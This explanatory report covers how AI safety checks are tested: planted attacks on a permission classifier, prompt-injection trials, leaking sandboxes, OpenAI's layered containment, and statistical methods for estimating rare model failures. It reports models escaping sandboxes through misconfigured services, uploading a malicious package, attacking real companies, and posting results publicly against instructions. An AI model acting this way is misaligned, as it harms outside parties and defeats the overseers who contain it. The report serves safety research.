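Planted attacks may not resemble real failures. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Attacks aimed at weaknesses may be harder to catch than real failures, but obvious malice can make an action easier to recognise. In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier missed real overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic data leaks.

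A modest difference of this kind could mislead a search as badly as a model that recognises tests could. In the running example, if the classifier missed planted cases 30% less often than real ones, even the loosest setting would seem to cause 9.1 points of harm, which is under the limit.

Planted attacks can also fail to test the check. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average even without auto mode, so the result is strong evidence of the models' own resistance but very weak evidence of what auto mode adds.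 The same attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is much better evidence of what a check contributes.

Developers can also use planted failures to estimate how many real ones their reviewers overlook. If reviewers notice 40 of 50 planted failures and also find 12 real ones, there are probably about 12/0.8 = 15 real failures in total. This would help with every method that relies on people reporting failures, provided planted failures are as easy to notice as real ones.

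### Sandboxes that leaked

Some failures appear only when an agent acts freely over many steps. A developer can watch for these in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. They can try even the loosest threshold there, as long as the sandbox does contain those actions.

It failed in all four incidents that Anthropic analysed in its September 2026 assessment. The models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a secret, and the misconfiguration described earlier gave them access to the internet.

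Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that programmers install most Python software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In four runs of another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outsiders' systems.

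Anthropic first described the incidents known in July as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

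So for a developer tuning a threshold, a sandbox is itself a safeguard with an unknown failure rate. Anthropic's first review found about one such run in 23,500. After the fourth incident, the company searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which makes the rate seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is much lower because most of those transcripts did not come from security tests, so the models had less reason to attack anything.

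Neither rate is a good estimate of the risk in the next sandbox. All seven runs were in tests built by one outside partner, and a single faulty configuration can expose every run that uses it. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of separately built environments than to the number of runs. A developer who has used 20 environments without a leak can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such environments leak. Some leaks also go unnoticed for months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it and it wasn't found until August.

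A sandbox that contained earlier models may not contain a newer one. OpenAI told its long-running model to post some results only to its internal Slack. The model followed conflicting instructions that came with the task, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

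### How OpenAI changed its containment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now contains models during research. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that those models had used an internal service for installing software to reach the internet and to leave messages for agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

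OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the files and tools a model can use, a virtual machine separates each job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors everything these models produce during research and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

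Three barriers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each failed once in 100 tests and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million tests. If a tenth of each barrier's failures came from a cause that made all three fail, the barriers would fail together about once in 1,000 tests.

OpenAI looks for such weaknesses by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. These discoveries let OpenAI fix weaknesses before a model in training could exploit them, but don't show how many remain.

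One model escaped its sandbox after the July break-in. On September 20, an agent working on a search exercise used a misconfigured name server, which looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added more barriers.

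OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, or if the system itself goes down. This removes most of the delay seen in September. How long a model can remain uncontained now depends mainly on how quickly monitoring detects it, which could still take 15 minutes at September's speed.

Better containment does not make sandbox results more realistic, and cutting off internet access may even make a test less like ordinary use. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real use.

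A sandbox also reveals failures only in situations that someone thought to build. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even in a perfectly sealed and realistic sandbox, producing a one-in-a-million failure would take millions of runs. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* notes that the rarest failures matter partly because an AI system that wanted to evade its overseers might misbehave only in the few cases where they were sure to miss it, and a test of ordinary size would contain none of those cases.

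Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, a precisely specified distribution D of inputs, and a yes-or-no property C of the model's outputs, the task is to estimate

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D

when this is too small to measure by random sampling. They studied a simple version, in which the event was that a small language model would choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output.

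"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on tokens whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It measured those probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type. It then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, in which random sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

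One family of methods, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is an input's probability in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the altered mix, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model fails half the time when its input contains a strange word, which one input in a million does. The developer puts the word in half of 1,000 test inputs and sees 250 failures. Each counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimate is

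250 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.0000005

This is the correct answer, one in 2 million, from only 1,000 runs.

In practice, the developer doesn't know in advance which word to add, so Wu and Hilton's methods use the model's gradients, which show how much each change to the input would raise the score of the target token. One method, which adjusts the probability of every input token separately, worked better on smaller models. The other, a guided random walk that changes one token at a time, worked better on larger ones, probably because it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

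Both methods beat random sampling and every alternative that Wu and Hilton tried. But they have to find inputs that cause the failure, so if the trigger is something like a secret password, they will probably estimate the failure's probability as zero. That makes it risky to rely on them for the deliberate, hidden failures that worry UK AISI.

### Extrapolating from common cases

Other methods estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example. The simplest records how far each ordinary output was from the failure and fits a bell curve to those distances. If the failure lies five standard deviations from the average, the curve gives it a probability of about one in 3.5 million. At 4.5 standard deviations, the probability is about 12 times higher, so a small error in the fit can greatly change the estimate. In Wu and Hilton's tests, a refined version of this method was barely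 better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Their better method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the internal numbers the model computes just before choosing its output. It splits the numbers from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs give a million combinations. If a failure requires unusual values of both parts, and each value occurs once in 1,000 runs, the developer would probably not see them together in 1,000 runs but would find about one such pair among the million combinations.

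The method works only if the two parts are independent. If the unusual values never occur together, it will still give a probability of one in a million for something that can't happen. The method did worse than importance sampling overall, but it can work where no search could find the trigger.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method tends to overestimate rare events. They propose an algorithm that approaches the failure in stages. It starts with a set of samples of the model's internal numbers, keeps those closest to producing the failure, and makes slightly altered copies of them to get a new set. It repeats this until the samples produce the failure, then multiplies the shares that passed each stage to estimate the failure's probability. If a tenth pass each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion,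 and it takes about 9,000 samples at 1,000 per stage.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted far more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer setting a safety threshold would usually prefer overestimates, although a method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate in some cases.

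Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton's earlier comparison used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, partly to deal with estimates of zero. A developer who needed such an estimate wouldn't have the true probabilities.

### From an estimate to a graded reading

In a safe search, every reading for disasters is zero until one happens. A reliable estimate would solve this problem. Suppose again that a disaster does 5 million points of damage and the limit is 10 points per million actions. The developer can then accept at most two disasters per trillion actions. That rate is 500 times lower than the lowest Wu and Hilton tested, but using near misses can bring the estimate within the range they tested. If one action in 1,000 is a near miss, the developer can count near misses directly and estimate only the chance that one becomes a disaster, which must be no more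 than two in a billion.

Suppose near misses stay at that rate and the estimated chance is 1 in a billion at s = 0.2 and 1.4 in a billion at s = 0.4. Multiplying each chance by the near-miss rate and the damage gives readings of 5 and 7 points, the same as in the running example, although no disaster has happened at either setting. A safe search could use those readings to decide how far to loosen the threshold next. If the developer could also get the near-miss rate at looser settings without live use, they could calculate harm for the whole scale and wouldn't need a safe search.

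The readings would have to be far more accurate than present methods can ensure. If the true probability could be twice the estimate, the true value for a reading of 5 might be 10, which leaves no room to loosen the threshold. More runs would not remove an error caused by a wrong assumption about the model's internal numbers.

The tests so far also involve models with at most four layers, single-token outputs, and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently. Dangerous behaviour usually takes many steps. Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could still define such behaviour precisely by having a second model judge the output, but the estimate would then include that model's mistakes.

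The method also needs a fixed distribution of inputs. To estimate how often a coding agent causes accidents, a developer could try to build one from a large sample of real tasks. But attackers who misuse a model choose their inputs and change them when they learn what gets through, so an estimate based on last month's prompts could be far too low for next month's.
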